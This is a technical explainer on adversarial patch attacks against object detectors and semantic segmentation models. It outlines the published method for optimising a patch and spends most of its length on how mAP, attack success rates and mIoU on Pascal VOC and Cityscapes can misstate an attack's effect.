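# Adversarial patch attacks on object detection and semantic segmentation, measured on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes

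## The patch, the two tasks and the two benchmarks

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimised so that a neural network makes mistakes when the patch is in the picture. It may be a square pasted into an image file or a printed sticker on a real wall. The patch is visible, unlike the better-known adversarial examples that use noise too faint to notice. The attacks covered here target object detectors, which draw labelled boxes around the things in a photograph, and semantic segmentation models, which give every pixel a class such as road or person. The detection benchmark is Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs last updated in 2012, and the segmentation benchmark is Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 2016.

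The adversarial patch goes back to *Adversarial Patch* (2017), by Brown, Mané and colleagues. They printed a sticker and laid it on a table next to a banana. VGG16, a network that assigns one label to a whole image, classified the scene as "banana" with 97% confidence without the sticker and as "toaster" with 99% confidence with it. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defending such classifiers, credits Brown's team with the first patch attack and lists one concurrent attack, LaVAN (Localized and Visible Adversarial Noise).

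Brown and colleagues also guessed how the patch would affect other tasks. A classifier has to choose one label even when the picture holds several things, so they reasoned that it learns to find the most salient item, and that the patch works by being more salient than any real object. A detector or segmentation model doesn't have to choose a single label, so they expected it to label the toaster patch a toaster, with no effect on the rest of the picture. Much of what follows bears on how far that guess holds.

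### How an attacker makes a patch

Let $x$ be an image with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $p$ be an array of the same size that holds the patch. The mask $m$ is 1 at the pixels where the patch sits and 0 everywhere else. The patched image is

$$x' = x \odot (1 - m) + p \odot m,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Inside the mask the original pixels are gone and the patch stands in their place; outside it nothing changes. The letters vary between papers. In the survey by Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, $p$ is the mask and $\delta$ the patch, which is an easy way to get confused.

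To find $p$, the attacker holds the network's weights fixed and picks a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that is low when the network errs in the desired way. One step then consists of building $x'$, running the network on it, and computing how the loss would change with each pixel. Only pixels under the mask count, so the update is

$$p \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(p - \eta\, m \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x'}\right),$$

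with $\eta$ the step size. Clipping puts any value that has strayed outside the legal range back at its edge: a pixel at 0.95 that the gradient pushes to 1.10 ends up at 1. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, start from an all-black patch and run up to 250 such iterations on an image, stopping early if the detector no longer finds any object of the class under attack. (They use the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size, in place of the plain gradient step above.)

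Without clipping, the patch's pixel values can leave the range that a screen or printer can produce, so the result may not be a valid image. Sharma and colleagues and Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Carpet-bombing patch*, both point out that DPatch, an early patch against detectors, had this flaw.

In a faint-noise attack, the attacker computes $x' = x + \delta$ and may change every pixel, but none by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. A patch changes few pixels but may turn any of them from black to white. Saha and colleagues used a patch of 100 × 100 pixels in a 416 × 416 image, under 6% of the area. A patch is more practical for an attacker in the physical world because it requires a printer and glue, whereas noise requires access to the image after the camera has taken it. Patches also undermine defences that assume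 the attacked image is close to the original in pixel space, because a patched image can be very far from it.

### Kinds of attack

A patch optimised on a single photograph is a per-image patch, and it owes nothing to any other photograph. A universal patch comes from many images at once: the attacker loops over a training set, keeps $p$ the same throughout, and then tests it on images that played no part in the optimisation. Saha and colleagues made both sorts. Brown and colleagues asked for more still, since their patch had to work on unseen images and also at random positions, sizes and angles. They maximised an average over all of these,

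$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\log \Pr\left(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\right)\right],$$

where $A$ applies a transformation $t$ (a rotation, say) to the patch and pastes it into image $x$ at location $l$, and $\hat{y}$ is the label the attacker wants. The name for this is expectation over transformation, or EOT. If the location is fixed and there is no transformation, $A$ reduces to the mask formula above. The extra demands cost area. Brown's team noted that changing one pixel of a 32 × 32 image is enough to fool a classifier on most images, provided the attacker tailors the change to each image and accepts any wrong label; their own patches had to be far larger.

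An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a specific wrong label, such as "toaster", and untargeted if any wrong label will do. These terms fit detectors less well. In what Saha and colleagues call a blindness attack, the attacker chooses a class to remove from the output, such as pedestrians, but has no preference about what the detector reports instead.

A patch's position matters as much as its purpose. Some patches overlap the object under attack, like stickers on a stop sign or a printed pattern on a person. A contextual patch doesn't touch any of the objects it affects. Saha's team put theirs in the top-left corner and kept only images in which no object of the chosen class reached that corner. This tests the 2017 guess more fairly than an overlapping patch would, because covering an object may hide it whatever the covering looks like. The corner patch did make the detector miss objects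 elsewhere in the image. That is only indirect evidence against the guess, because Brown's team had in mind a patch trained to be recognized as a toaster, while Saha's team trained theirs to stop the detector from finding other objects.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker optimises the patch using the weights of the model being tested. Transfer is the patch's effect on a different model, dataset or task. Brown's team measured transfer between models by training one patch on four ImageNet classifiers and testing it on a fifth. ImageNet is the large collection of labelled photographs on which most vision networks of the period were first trained. Papers often call such tests "black-box", but that term also covers attackers who can query the target model and see its outputs, so "transfer" is clearer. Sharma and colleagues write that an adversary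 can carry out a patch attack with no knowledge of the system. This is true of putting up a finished patch, but not of how Brown's and Saha's patches were made, since both were trained using gradients through known weights.

### What the networks output

Most detectors and segmentation models have two parts. A backbone, also called the encoder, turns the image into feature maps, which are coarse grids with a long list of numbers at each position. A task head then turns the features into the model's output. YOLOv2, the detector that Saha's team attacked, was built this way. In *YOLO9000*, Redmon and Farhadi (2016) first trained a 19-layer classifier, Darknet-19, on ImageNet. They then replaced its last layer with four new ones that output boxes, and trained the result on detection. Labarbarie and colleagues stress that the same encoder is often used in several networks with different tasks.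 A patch that corrupts the encoder's features therefore corrupts the input to every head that uses them, though this alone doesn't determine how badly each head fails.

A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. YOLOv2 produces this list in one pass by dividing the image into a grid and predicting boxes from every cell. With a 416 × 416 input, the grid has 13 × 13 cells and each cell predicts five boxes, for a total of 845 boxes.

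Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) detects objects in two stages. A small network first proposes rectangles that probably contain an object of some kind, then a second module classifies them and adjusts their edges. Both stages use the same convolutional features.

For each box, YOLOv2 outputs four numbers for its position and size, an objectness score (roughly, the estimated probability that the box contains an object), and one score per class. The confidence in a class is the objectness multiplied by that class's score. An attacker can therefore suppress a detection by lowering either factor, and Saha's team attacked only the class score.

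Most of the 845 boxes are useless, and several usually cover the same object. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the most confident box, deletes others of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats with the next most confident box remaining. This step involves no learning, but it runs before the boxes are scored, so a patch that adds or removes boxes affects the score only by changing which boxes are left after it.

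A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel in the image. Its head computes a score for every class at each position, and the model picks the class with the highest score. It outputs no boxes or object counts, so two parked cars that touch in the image form a single "car" region. *BiSeNet* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) is a segmentation model built to run in real time. One of its branches, the Context Path, shrinks the image quickly so that each position in the feature map draws on a large part of the scene, called its receptive field.

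### Intersection over union

Both tasks lean on the same measure of overlap. For two regions $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{\mathrm{area}(A \cap B)}{\mathrm{area}(A \cup B)},$$

which is 1 when the regions coincide and 0 when they do not meet. Take two 100 × 100 boxes, one shifted 50 pixels to the right of the other. They share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is one third. It is a harsher measure than the eye expects, given that half of each box lies inside the other.

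The two tasks use IoU differently. Detection uses it as a threshold. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, their retrospective on the benchmark, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues count a predicted box as correct only if its IoU with the true box exceeds 50%, and a tighter fit beyond that does not improve the score. (Non-maximum suppression commonly applies a similar threshold to the IoU between two predicted boxes.) Segmentation uses IoU as the score for each class, dividing the correctly labelled pixels by all pixels that carry the class in the prediction, the ground truth or both. If IoU fell from 0.9 to 0.6, a detection would still count as correct, but a segmentation class would lose 30 points. The headline figures, mean average precision (mAP) for detectors and mean IoU (mIoU) for segmentation models, are therefore not on the same scale.

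### Pascal VOC and Cityscapes

Pascal VOC (Visual Object Classes) was both a yearly competition and a dataset. It began in 2005 with four classes and reached its final twenty in 2007: person, six animals (bird, cat, cow, dog, horse, sheep), seven vehicles (aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, motorbike, train) and six household objects (bottle, chair, dining table, potted plant, sofa, TV/monitor). For the 2007 edition, described in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues drew on half a million Flickr photographs and annotated 9,963 of them, with boxes around 24,640 objects. They used 5,011 images for training and validation and 4,952 for testing. The classes vary widely in size, from 9,218 people to 421 dining tables, but each class counts equally in the mean score.

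Segmentation was a side event in Pascal VOC 2007, with 632 images, but by 2012 it had become one of the three main challenges. The 2012 edition has 11,540 training and validation images for detection and 2,913 for segmentation. The segmentation set is smaller because labelling it takes more work. According to Everingham and colleagues, outlining an object can easily take ten times as long as drawing a box around it. The organisers released the test labels for 2007 but never those for 2012, so the 2007 edition is more convenient for researchers who want to paste patches into test images and score the results themselves. Saha's team used the 2007 edition.

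The images in Cityscapes come from a stereo camera behind the windscreen of a car. For *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) recorded in 50 cities, most of them German, from spring to autumn, and deliberately avoided heavy rain and snow. Annotators labelled 5,000 images finely, spending more than an hour and a half on each, and another 20,000 coarsely. The finely labelled images are split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation and 1,525 for testing, and no city appears in more than one split. Each image measures 1024 × 2048 pixels. The labels cover 30 classes, but the benchmark uses only 19 because the rest are too rare. Since the test labels are not public here either, Labarbarie and colleagues measured their patches on the 500 validation images.

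A patch is more likely to cover something the benchmark scores in Cityscapes than in VOC. A VOC 2007 image has about two and a half annotated objects on average, so there is often room for a patch that covers none of them. A finely labelled Cityscapes image has on average 7 people and nearly 12 vehicles, and 97% of its pixels are labelled, including road and sky, so a patch placed anywhere almost certainly covers part of a labelled class. Labarbarie's team therefore excluded the pixels under the patch from the score, so that only the patch's effect on the rest of the image counts.

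## How mean average precision registers an attack on a detector

A detector run over the Pascal VOC test images returns thousands of labelled boxes, and mean average precision (mAP) reduces them to one number. When a patch lowers that number, the drop alone doesn't show whether the detector lost objects it used to find, or still found them all but also reported objects that aren't there.

### From a list of boxes to a score

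The calculation runs separately for each class. For cars, the scoring program gathers every box labelled "car" from all the test images into one list, sorts it by confidence, highest first, and marks each box in turn as correct or false. Everingham and Winn (2007) give the rule in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit*, the manual for that year's competition. A correct box must exceed the IoU threshold of 0.5, and each true car can account for only one correct box, so five boxes on the same car count as one correct detection and four false ones. The program skips objects that the annotators flagged as "difficult", such as those that are hard to identify without the rest of the scene.

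After the first $k$ boxes, precision is the share of those $k$ that are correct, and recall is the share of all true cars found so far. Recall never falls as the program moves down the list. Precision falls with each false box and rises with each correct one, unless it is already 1. Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve, which for a perfect detector stays at precision 1 until recall reaches 1.

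Real curves are jagged, so VOC smooths them. At each recall $r$ it replaces the precision with the best precision found at that recall or any higher one:

$$\tilde{p}(r) = \max_{r' \ge r} p(r').$$

This interpolation reduces the effect of what Everingham and colleagues call the "wiggles" in the curve. Up to 2009, VOC then read the smoothed curve at eleven evenly spaced recalls and averaged the readings to get the class's average precision (AP):

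$$\mathrm{AP}_{11} = \frac{1}{11} \sum_{r \in \{0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,1\}} \tilde{p}(r).$$

From 2010 on, the organisers used every point on the curve instead. If $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ are the recalls at which another correct box turns up, and $r_0 = 0$, the later rule is the area under the smoothed curve:

$$\mathrm{AP}_{\text{all}} = \sum_i (r_i - r_{i-1})\, \tilde{p}(r_i).$$

Detectron2, an open-source library for object detection, implements both rules and lets users choose between them. Averaging AP over the twenty classes gives mAP, which papers usually report as a percentage.

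### Two attacks, one score

Suppose ten test images each contain one object of the same class. Without a patch, the detector finds all ten objects and reports nothing else, so AP is 1.

Now a patch makes the detector report one phantom object in each image, with such high confidence that the ten phantoms outrank the ten correct boxes. Precision is 0 after the first ten boxes. The eleventh box is correct, which brings precision to 1/11, the twelfth brings it to 2/12, and the last brings it to 10/20. Since precision keeps rising, the smoothed curve is flat at its final value, and AP is 0.5 under either rule. The detector has missed nothing. (Without the smoothing, the average would be 0.33, so interpolation softens the penalty for phantoms.)

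A different patch makes the detector miss five of the ten objects and adds no false boxes. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, where the curve ends. The all-point rule gives 0.5 again. The 11-point rule gives 6/11, or about 0.55, because precision is 1 at six of its eleven recall levels (0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.5).

An AP of 0.5 can result from an attack that makes a car's detector report phantom pedestrians, which causes needless braking, or from one that makes it miss real pedestrians, which causes collisions. AP also depends on how the phantoms rank by confidence. If the detector finds all $N$ objects but ranks $F$ phantoms above them, AP is $N/(N+F)$. If it ranks the phantoms below every correct box, AP stays at 1.

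Averaging over classes limits how far phantom detections of a single class can lower mAP. A phantom television can lower only the television AP, so a patch whose only effect is to add televisions lowers a VOC detector's mAP by at most five points. Brown's team guessed in 2017 that a detector would label a toaster patch a toaster and that its other detections would not change. If so, the patch would cause a large drop in one class's AP and a small drop in mAP. But a serious attack can also lower mAP only slightly. In tests by Saha and colleagues, YOLOv2's AP for people on clean images was 75.6, so a patch that hid every person and affected nothing else would lower mAP by less than four points.

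### The number 9.09

The 11-point rule has a side effect that appears only when an attack is nearly total. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) attacked YOLO and Faster R-CNN on VOC 2007 and reported mAP close to zero. The value 9.09 recurs in their per-class results, appearing as 9.10 in a row rounded to one decimal. With a targeted patch, Faster R-CNN scores 9.09 on dogs, people and sofas, as does YOLO on birds, cars and televisions. With an untargeted patch, YOLO scores 9.10 on seven classes.

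The attack leaves dogs and sofas with the same score of 9.09%, which is probably 1/11 rounded to two decimals. If the top-ranked box for a class is correct, the smoothed precision at recall 0 is 1. If the detector also finds fewer than a tenth of the objects in that class, the other ten readings are 0, and AP is exactly 1/11. This is an inference from the formula and the printed numbers, but other entries in the same tables fit it too. The values 4.55, 3.03, 2.27, 1.82, 1.52 and 1.30 are 9.09 divided by 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The formula produces them when the first correct box is ranked second through seventh, provided precision is no higher further down the list.

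A single detected sofa is therefore enough for a score of 9.09 if it ranks first, so the score doesn't mean that 9% of the sofas survived the attack. With 250 sofas in the test set, the all-point rule would give the same result a score of 0.4. In the untargeted YOLO row, the twenty class scores average 3.4, and the seven scores of 9.10 account for 3.2 of that. The paper prints this mean as 0.00, which contradicts its own entries. A few points hardly matter next to a clean mAP of 65.7, but they matter when ranking two attacks that both leave mAP in the low single digits, because the difference may be due to a few correct detections that happened to rank first.

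### Deleting the phantoms

Saha's team wanted to show that a patch in the corner of an image can make a detector miss objects elsewhere, which ordinary mAP couldn't establish. They suspected that a patch could produce enough false boxes at its own location to dominate the score while the real objects stayed detected, so they deleted every false positive overlapping the patch before computing AP. In the ten-image example, this restores AP to 1 if the phantoms sit on the patch, but AP stays at 0.5 when the five objects vanish.

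The deletion removes from the score the effect that Brown's team predicted, in which the detector detects the patch as an object, even though this is a real failure. Saha and colleagues accept this because, for a self-driving car, failing to detect pedestrians can do more harm than detecting many that aren't there. The score still reflects more than lost objects. False boxes away from the patch count, and AP can also fall when a correct box loses enough confidence to rank below the detector's ordinary mistakes, even though the object is still detected.

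Their restriction to images in which no object of the class reaches the patch also has a drawback, because each class is then tested on a different set of images. It keeps 1,286 of 2,097 images for people and 73 of 98 for sheep, but only 160 of 332 for cats, probably because a cat often fills the frame. The remaining cats are therefore likely to be smaller or further from the corner than VOC cats in general.

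Class scores are unstable when a class has few images. To test universal patches, the team split each filtered set in half, which left 36 test images for sheep. Without a patch, the detector scores 79.9 on sheep over the full filtered set and 89.1 on the half used for testing, a difference of about nine points. The mean over all classes is steadier (76.0 and 76.9), though it gives the same weight to the 36 sheep images as to the 643 images for people.

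Saha's team also used separate patches for each class. The mAP they report after their universal attack, about 20 points below the clean score, is therefore an average over twenty attacks, each scored only on the class it was meant to hide. Liu's team scored one patch on all twenty classes and included its false boxes in the scoring. Comparing the two results doesn't show which patch is stronger, even though both are called mAP on VOC 2007.

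### The confidence threshold

Before AP is computed, a detector discards boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold. Saha's team set it at 0.005, which keeps almost every box. A low threshold suits AP because it extends the precision-recall curve to high recall, and because false boxes at the bottom of the confidence ranking reduce AP little or not at all.

A low confidence threshold can also make an attack look harmless. Suppose a patch lowers the confidence of all ten correct boxes in the example from 0.9 to 0.1 and adds no false boxes. AP depends on how the boxes are ordered by confidence, and that order hasn't changed, so AP is still 1 at a threshold of 0.005. A system that acts only on boxes above 0.5 would find nothing, and AP computed at that threshold would be 0. An mAP figure is therefore hard to interpret without its confidence threshold, and a benchmark's threshold may be far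 from the one a working system would use.

In one experiment, Saha and colleagues trained each patch to push objectness, rather than the class score, below the threshold of 0.005. A box's confidence can't exceed its objectness, so any box pushed below the threshold drops off the list of detections. The 17.5-point fall in mAP that they report therefore applies to that threshold, and a patch that lowered objectness only to 0.01 would have counted as a failure.

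### Counting missed objects instead

Attack success rate (ASR) avoids the phantom problem by counting missed objects directly. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{TP}}{N},$$

where $\mathrm{TP}$ is the number of objects that still have a correct box once the patch is in place and $N$ is the number of objects in the ground truth. False boxes don't enter into it.

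Cao's team, who study patches worn by pedestrians, object to both ASR and mAP because a box still needs an IoU above 0.5 to count as correct. A box that exactly covers the upper half of a pedestrian's true box has an IoU of 0.5, so the pedestrian counts as missed and, for mAP, the box also counts as a false positive, even though a car would still have reason to brake. They also describe patches that break one good box into several poor ones, for instance one on the head and another over the patch and legs. The extra boxes lower precision although the detector has clearly detected the person. They argue that both effects lead researchers to overestimate how well patches work.

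The duplicates lower AP less than the poor fit does. If one of the boxes on a person passes the IoU test, the person counts as found and the other boxes reduce only precision. In the ten-image example, one duplicate ranked directly behind each correct box lowers all-point AP to 0.61, and duplicates ranked behind all the correct boxes don't lower it at all. AP falls to zero only if no box passes. The 0.5 threshold isn't especially strict, since a box of the right size has to shift sideways by a third of its width before its IoU drops to 0.5.

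Poorly fitting boxes seem to be a by-product of attacks on confidence. When the best box loses its high score, non-maximum suppression no longer deletes the worse boxes around it, and one of those may end up in the output. Cao and colleagues also trained a patch to reduce IoU alone. It lowered IoU to around 0.6, but the detector still found the person, even when they optimised the patch on a single image.

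They propose a measure called the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR). An object $b$ counts as successfully attacked only if no output box $d$ touches it at all:

$$A(b) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{IoU}(b, d) = 0 \text{ for every output box } d, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An image counts as successfully attacked if $A(b) = 1$ for at least one person in it. PASR is the share of such images among those in which the detector found at least one person before the attack. The paper argues for counting by image because one unseen pedestrian is enough for a collision, and it cites an American rule on automatic braking that requires a 100% pass rate in its pedestrian tests.

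Here are all the measures on the ten-image example:

| Effect of the patch | AP (all-point) | AP (11-point) | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten phantoms outrank the correct boxes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Five objects vanish | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Every box shrinks to the upper half of its object | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Confidence falls to 0.1, threshold 0.005 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence falls to 0.1, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

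### Does mAP overstate attacks?

Cao's team scored a dozen older patches, random noise and their own attack with all three measures. They used photographs of people and street scenes from datasets other than VOC, and treated the detector's output on the clean image as the ground truth. An unpatched image therefore always scores perfectly, and their mAP values are higher than VOC figures would be. The table shows their results for random noise and two earlier attacks, AdvTshirt and T-SEA, both trained on YOLOv2 and tested on two other detectors. More damaging attacks produce lower mAP and higher ASR and PASR.

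| Patch | Faster R-CNN: mAP | ASR | PASR | YOLOv3: mAP | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5 | 17.0 | 23.1 | 87.6 | 12.1 | 17.0 |
| AdvTshirt | 62.9 | 36.5 | 44.9 | 66.8 | 32.6 | 39.8 |
| T-SEA | 53.4 | 32.4 | 26.0 | 32.2 | 52.3 | 36.2 |

The T-SEA results support the claim. On Faster R-CNN, T-SEA lowers mAP by 29 points more than random noise does, but it makes someone disappear completely in only 3% more of the images. AdvTshirt lowers mAP less but has a far higher PASR. It also has a higher ASR here, so false boxes probably account for part of T-SEA's apparent lead, and ASR is enough to detect that. The YOLOv3 results are a better argument for PASR. There T-SEA is well ahead on both mAP and ASR but slightly behind on PASR, as one would expect if many of the people counted as missed still had a poorly fitting box on them.

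The claim that the older measures give inflated figures doesn't hold in general. For most of the older patches, PASR is higher than ASR on most detectors, because PASR combines a strict test for each person with a lenient one for each image. If an image shows seven people and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of vanishing, at least one vanishes in 52% of images. Random noise alone counts as a success in 16% to 23% of images, depending on the detector, so a PASR of 26 means little until one subtracts that baseline.

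PASR can also err in the other direction. In a crowd, a box around one pedestrian will often overlap the person behind, who then counts as detected even if the detector missed him. A low confidence threshold has the same effect, because some weak box is likely to touch almost everyone. It is also an assumption that a car would brake for a box around half a pedestrian. Cao's team filmed a printed patch from a moving car, but they recorded what the detectors output and tested no braking system. Their evidence does show that mAP is an unreliable guide to how many people disappear from the detector's output. But a badly placed box is still an error, so mAP should fall on a benchmark for locating objects.

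### Scoring the class under attack

Many defences look for the patch and erase it before the detector runs, and some papers judged them by how accurately they located the patch. That accuracy does not always match how well a defence protects the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven defences against thirteen attacks on eleven detectors, with pedestrians as the objects under attack. NAPGuard located patches best, but attacks succeeded least often against detectors protected by NutNet, which was only average at locating patches.

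The defence PAD helps to explain the mismatch between mask overlap and AP. It tends to mark background as part of the patch, which lowers its overlap score but still removes the patch. On one family of patches, PAD's masks had an IoU of 21% with the true patch area, against 49% for NAPGuard, yet the detectors reached a person AP of 72.8 with PAD and 68.2 with NAPGuard.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the AP of the attacked object is the better measure. Their evidence is a little circular, because they judge defences by AP and ASR, which are both calculated from the same boxes around the same people. It is stronger evidence against scoring patch location than for choosing AP over other measures. AP for the attacked class does avoid being diluted by an average over twenty classes, and Saha's team had already reported their results class by class. But a mean over many detectors and patches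 can still hide poor results. NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard all average about 76 in person AP, but their worst results are 56, 41 and 47.

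## How mean intersection over union registers an attack on a segmentation model

A segmentation model has to give every pixel a class, whereas a detector can miss a car and report nothing in its place. When an attack stops the model from labeling a pixel "car", the model labels it road, building or some other class instead. Each wrong pixel therefore counts against two classes, the correct one and the predicted one. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) depends heavily on which two classes those are.

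### From pixels to a score

For each class $c$, the scoring program counts true positives ($\mathrm{TP}_c$, pixels of the class that the model labels correctly), false positives ($\mathrm{FP}_c$, pixels of other classes that the model assigns to $c$) and false negatives ($\mathrm{FN}_c$, pixels of the class that the model labels as something else). It adds up these counts over all the test images and only then divides:

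$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\mathrm{TP}_c}{\mathrm{TP}_c + \mathrm{FP}_c + \mathrm{FN}_c}, \qquad \mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \mathrm{IoU}_c,$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Adding up first avoids a problem with single images. If an image contains no pedestrians, one stray pixel labelled "pedestrian" is enough to give that class an IoU of 0.

Pixel accuracy and mean accuracy (mAcc) are simpler scores. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels that the model labels correctly. Mean accuracy is the average over classes of $\mathrm{TP}_c / (\mathrm{TP}_c + \mathrm{FN}_c)$, the share of each class's pixels that the model labels correctly.

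In a hypothetical street scene of 1,000 pixels, 800 are road, 150 are car and 50 are pedestrian. The model labels all of them correctly until a patch makes it mislabel 40.

| Error | Road IoU | Car IoU | Pedestrian IoU | mIoU | mAcc | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pedestrian pixels become road | 0.95 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 96% |
| 40 pedestrian pixels become car | 1 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 96% |
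| 40 road pixels become pedestrian | 0.95 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 96% |
| 40 road pixels become car | 0.95 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 96% |

Pixel accuracy is the same in every row, while mIoU ranges from 0.66 to 0.91. When pedestrians lose 40 of their 50 pixels to the road, their IoU falls to 10/50, while the road's barely changes, to 800/840. When the road loses 40 pixels to cars, its IoU falls to 760/800 and that of cars to 150/190. Before counting any effect on the class that gains the pixel, losing one pixel from a class of $n$ pixels lowers mIoU by $1/(Cn)$, so a lost pedestrian pixel lowers it sixteen times as much as a lost road pixel.

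An attack on one class has a limited effect on mean intersection over union when there are many classes. Cityscapes scores 19, so a patch that made the model label every pedestrian as road and changed nothing else would lower the mean by at most a little over five points.

Attackers usually optimise something other than mIoU. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, build their loss from the cross-entropy at each pixel, which rises as the model gives less probability to the right class. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the same quantity, but only for pixels that the model still labels correctly. Neither loss gives extra weight to rare classes, so the optimisation can increase it most on large surfaces such as road. A patch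 optimised to target rare classes might well lower mIoU further while changing the predicted labels of fewer pixels.

### Pixels under the patch

Now suppose the patch covers 86 of the road pixels in the same scene, and the model labels those 86 pixels "car" and gets everything else right. If the scoring program includes the pixels under the patch, mIoU is 0.84, a loss of 16 points even though the model makes no errors outside the patch. If the program skips them, mIoU is 1. It isn't clear that the 86 "car" labels are errors, because the annotators labelled the scene before anyone pasted a patch into it, and the road there is no longer visible.

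Rossolini's team exclude the patch pixels when they calculate mean intersection over union on Cityscapes, as Labarbarie's team did. For images from the driving simulator CARLA, where the patch is on a virtual billboard, they include every pixel and warn that this lowers the scores. The two sets of results are therefore not directly comparable.

Leaving the patch's pixels out of the score works for measuring whether damage spreads beyond the patch, but it hides errors on the patch itself. If the model mislabelled only the patch, calling it a toaster as Brown's team expected, the score would not change. Saha's deletion of false boxes on the patch has the same drawback.

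### The random-patch baseline

An unoptimised patch can lower the score even when the patch pixels are left out, because it hides part of the scene that the model uses to label the surrounding pixels. ICNet, one of the real-time models that Rossolini and colleagues tested, has an mIoU of 0.78 on clean Cityscapes images. With two random patches that together cover about 8.6% of the image, it scores 0.68, and with two optimised patches of the same size, it scores 0.21. Lost context probably explains some of the drop from 0.78 to 0.68. Some may also come from scoring different pixels, since the patched scores leave out the covered pixels and the clean score doesn't. Random patches of the same size and in the same place share both effects, so the optimisation accounts for the further drop from 0.68 to 0.21.

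The choice of baseline can decide whether there was an attack at all. In one of the simulated streets, ICNet scored 0.43 with two random patches and 0.43 with two patches optimised by expectation over transformation. Its score on that street without patches was 0.53, so a comparison with the clean score would have shown a ten-point drop. (Patches fitted to the geometry of the street brought it to 0.39.)

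The baseline matters much less for small patches. *OmniPatch* (2026) reports scores for six segmentation models on clean images, with a random patch and with an optimised patch, where the patch covers 1.9% of the image. The random patch lowers the score by less than one point on every model, while the optimised patch lowers it by 7 to 15 points.

### True labels or the clean prediction

Segmentation models make mistakes on clean images too, and mIoU against the true labels counts those mistakes along with any the attack causes. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2019) also reports $\mathrm{mIoU}_u$, the mIoU between the model's output on the attacked image and its output on the clean one. It equals 1 when the attack leaves the output unchanged, however inaccurate the model is. An $\mathrm{mIoU}_u$ of 0.7 means the attack changed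 the output substantially. The paper's five networks have a clean mIoU between 0.64 and 0.73 against the true labels, so a reader who mistook that 0.7 for ordinary mIoU might think the attack had no effect.

Comparing the attacked output with the true labels measures the quality of the output that a car would have to rely on. $\mathrm{mIoU}_u$, which uses the clean prediction as the reference instead, isolates what the attack changed, so it falls even when the patch corrects a mistake.

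Nakka and Salzmann's results also show how strongly rare classes affect mIoU on real images. They added optimised noise to a central rectangle covering 2.3% of each Cityscapes image. The noise altered the pixels by a limited amount instead of replacing them, so this is not quite a patch in the sense used here. On FCN, an early segmentation network, 4% of pixels changed class, about the same share as in the toy scene, and $\mathrm{mIoU}_u$ fell 22 points to 0.78. This test counted pixels inside the rectangle, so more than half of the changed pixels could lie there.

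The attack pixel success rate (APSR) goes back to the true labels. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, take it from earlier work by Rony and colleagues and define it as the share of pixels with a wrong label after the attack:

$$\mathrm{APSR} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}_i(x') \neq y_i\right].$$

Here $I$ is the set of pixels, $\hat{y}_i(x')$ the predicted class of pixel $i$ in the attacked image, and $y_i$ its true class. The rate equals one minus pixel accuracy, and its name is misleading because it isn't zero without an attack. On clean Cityscapes images it ranges from 4.00% for DDRNet to 6.84% for DeepLabv3+. Yet DeepLabv3+ has the highest clean mIoU of the four networks tested, 78.9, while HRNet mislabels fewer pixels (5.48%) and has an mIoU of only 70.5. Maag and Fischer halved the image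 size for their attack experiments, so the two measures may have been taken under different conditions, but the reversal is what one would expect if DeepLabv3+ does better on rare classes.

Rossolini's team had no labels for their video of a printed poster, filmed from a moving car, so they painted the poster white in each frame, ran the model again, and used that second output as the reference. Their "adversarial effect" is the share of pixels outside the poster on which the two outputs disagree. It resembles APSR, but it leaves out the patch and uses the model's own prediction in place of the true labels.

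### When the attacker wants a particular label

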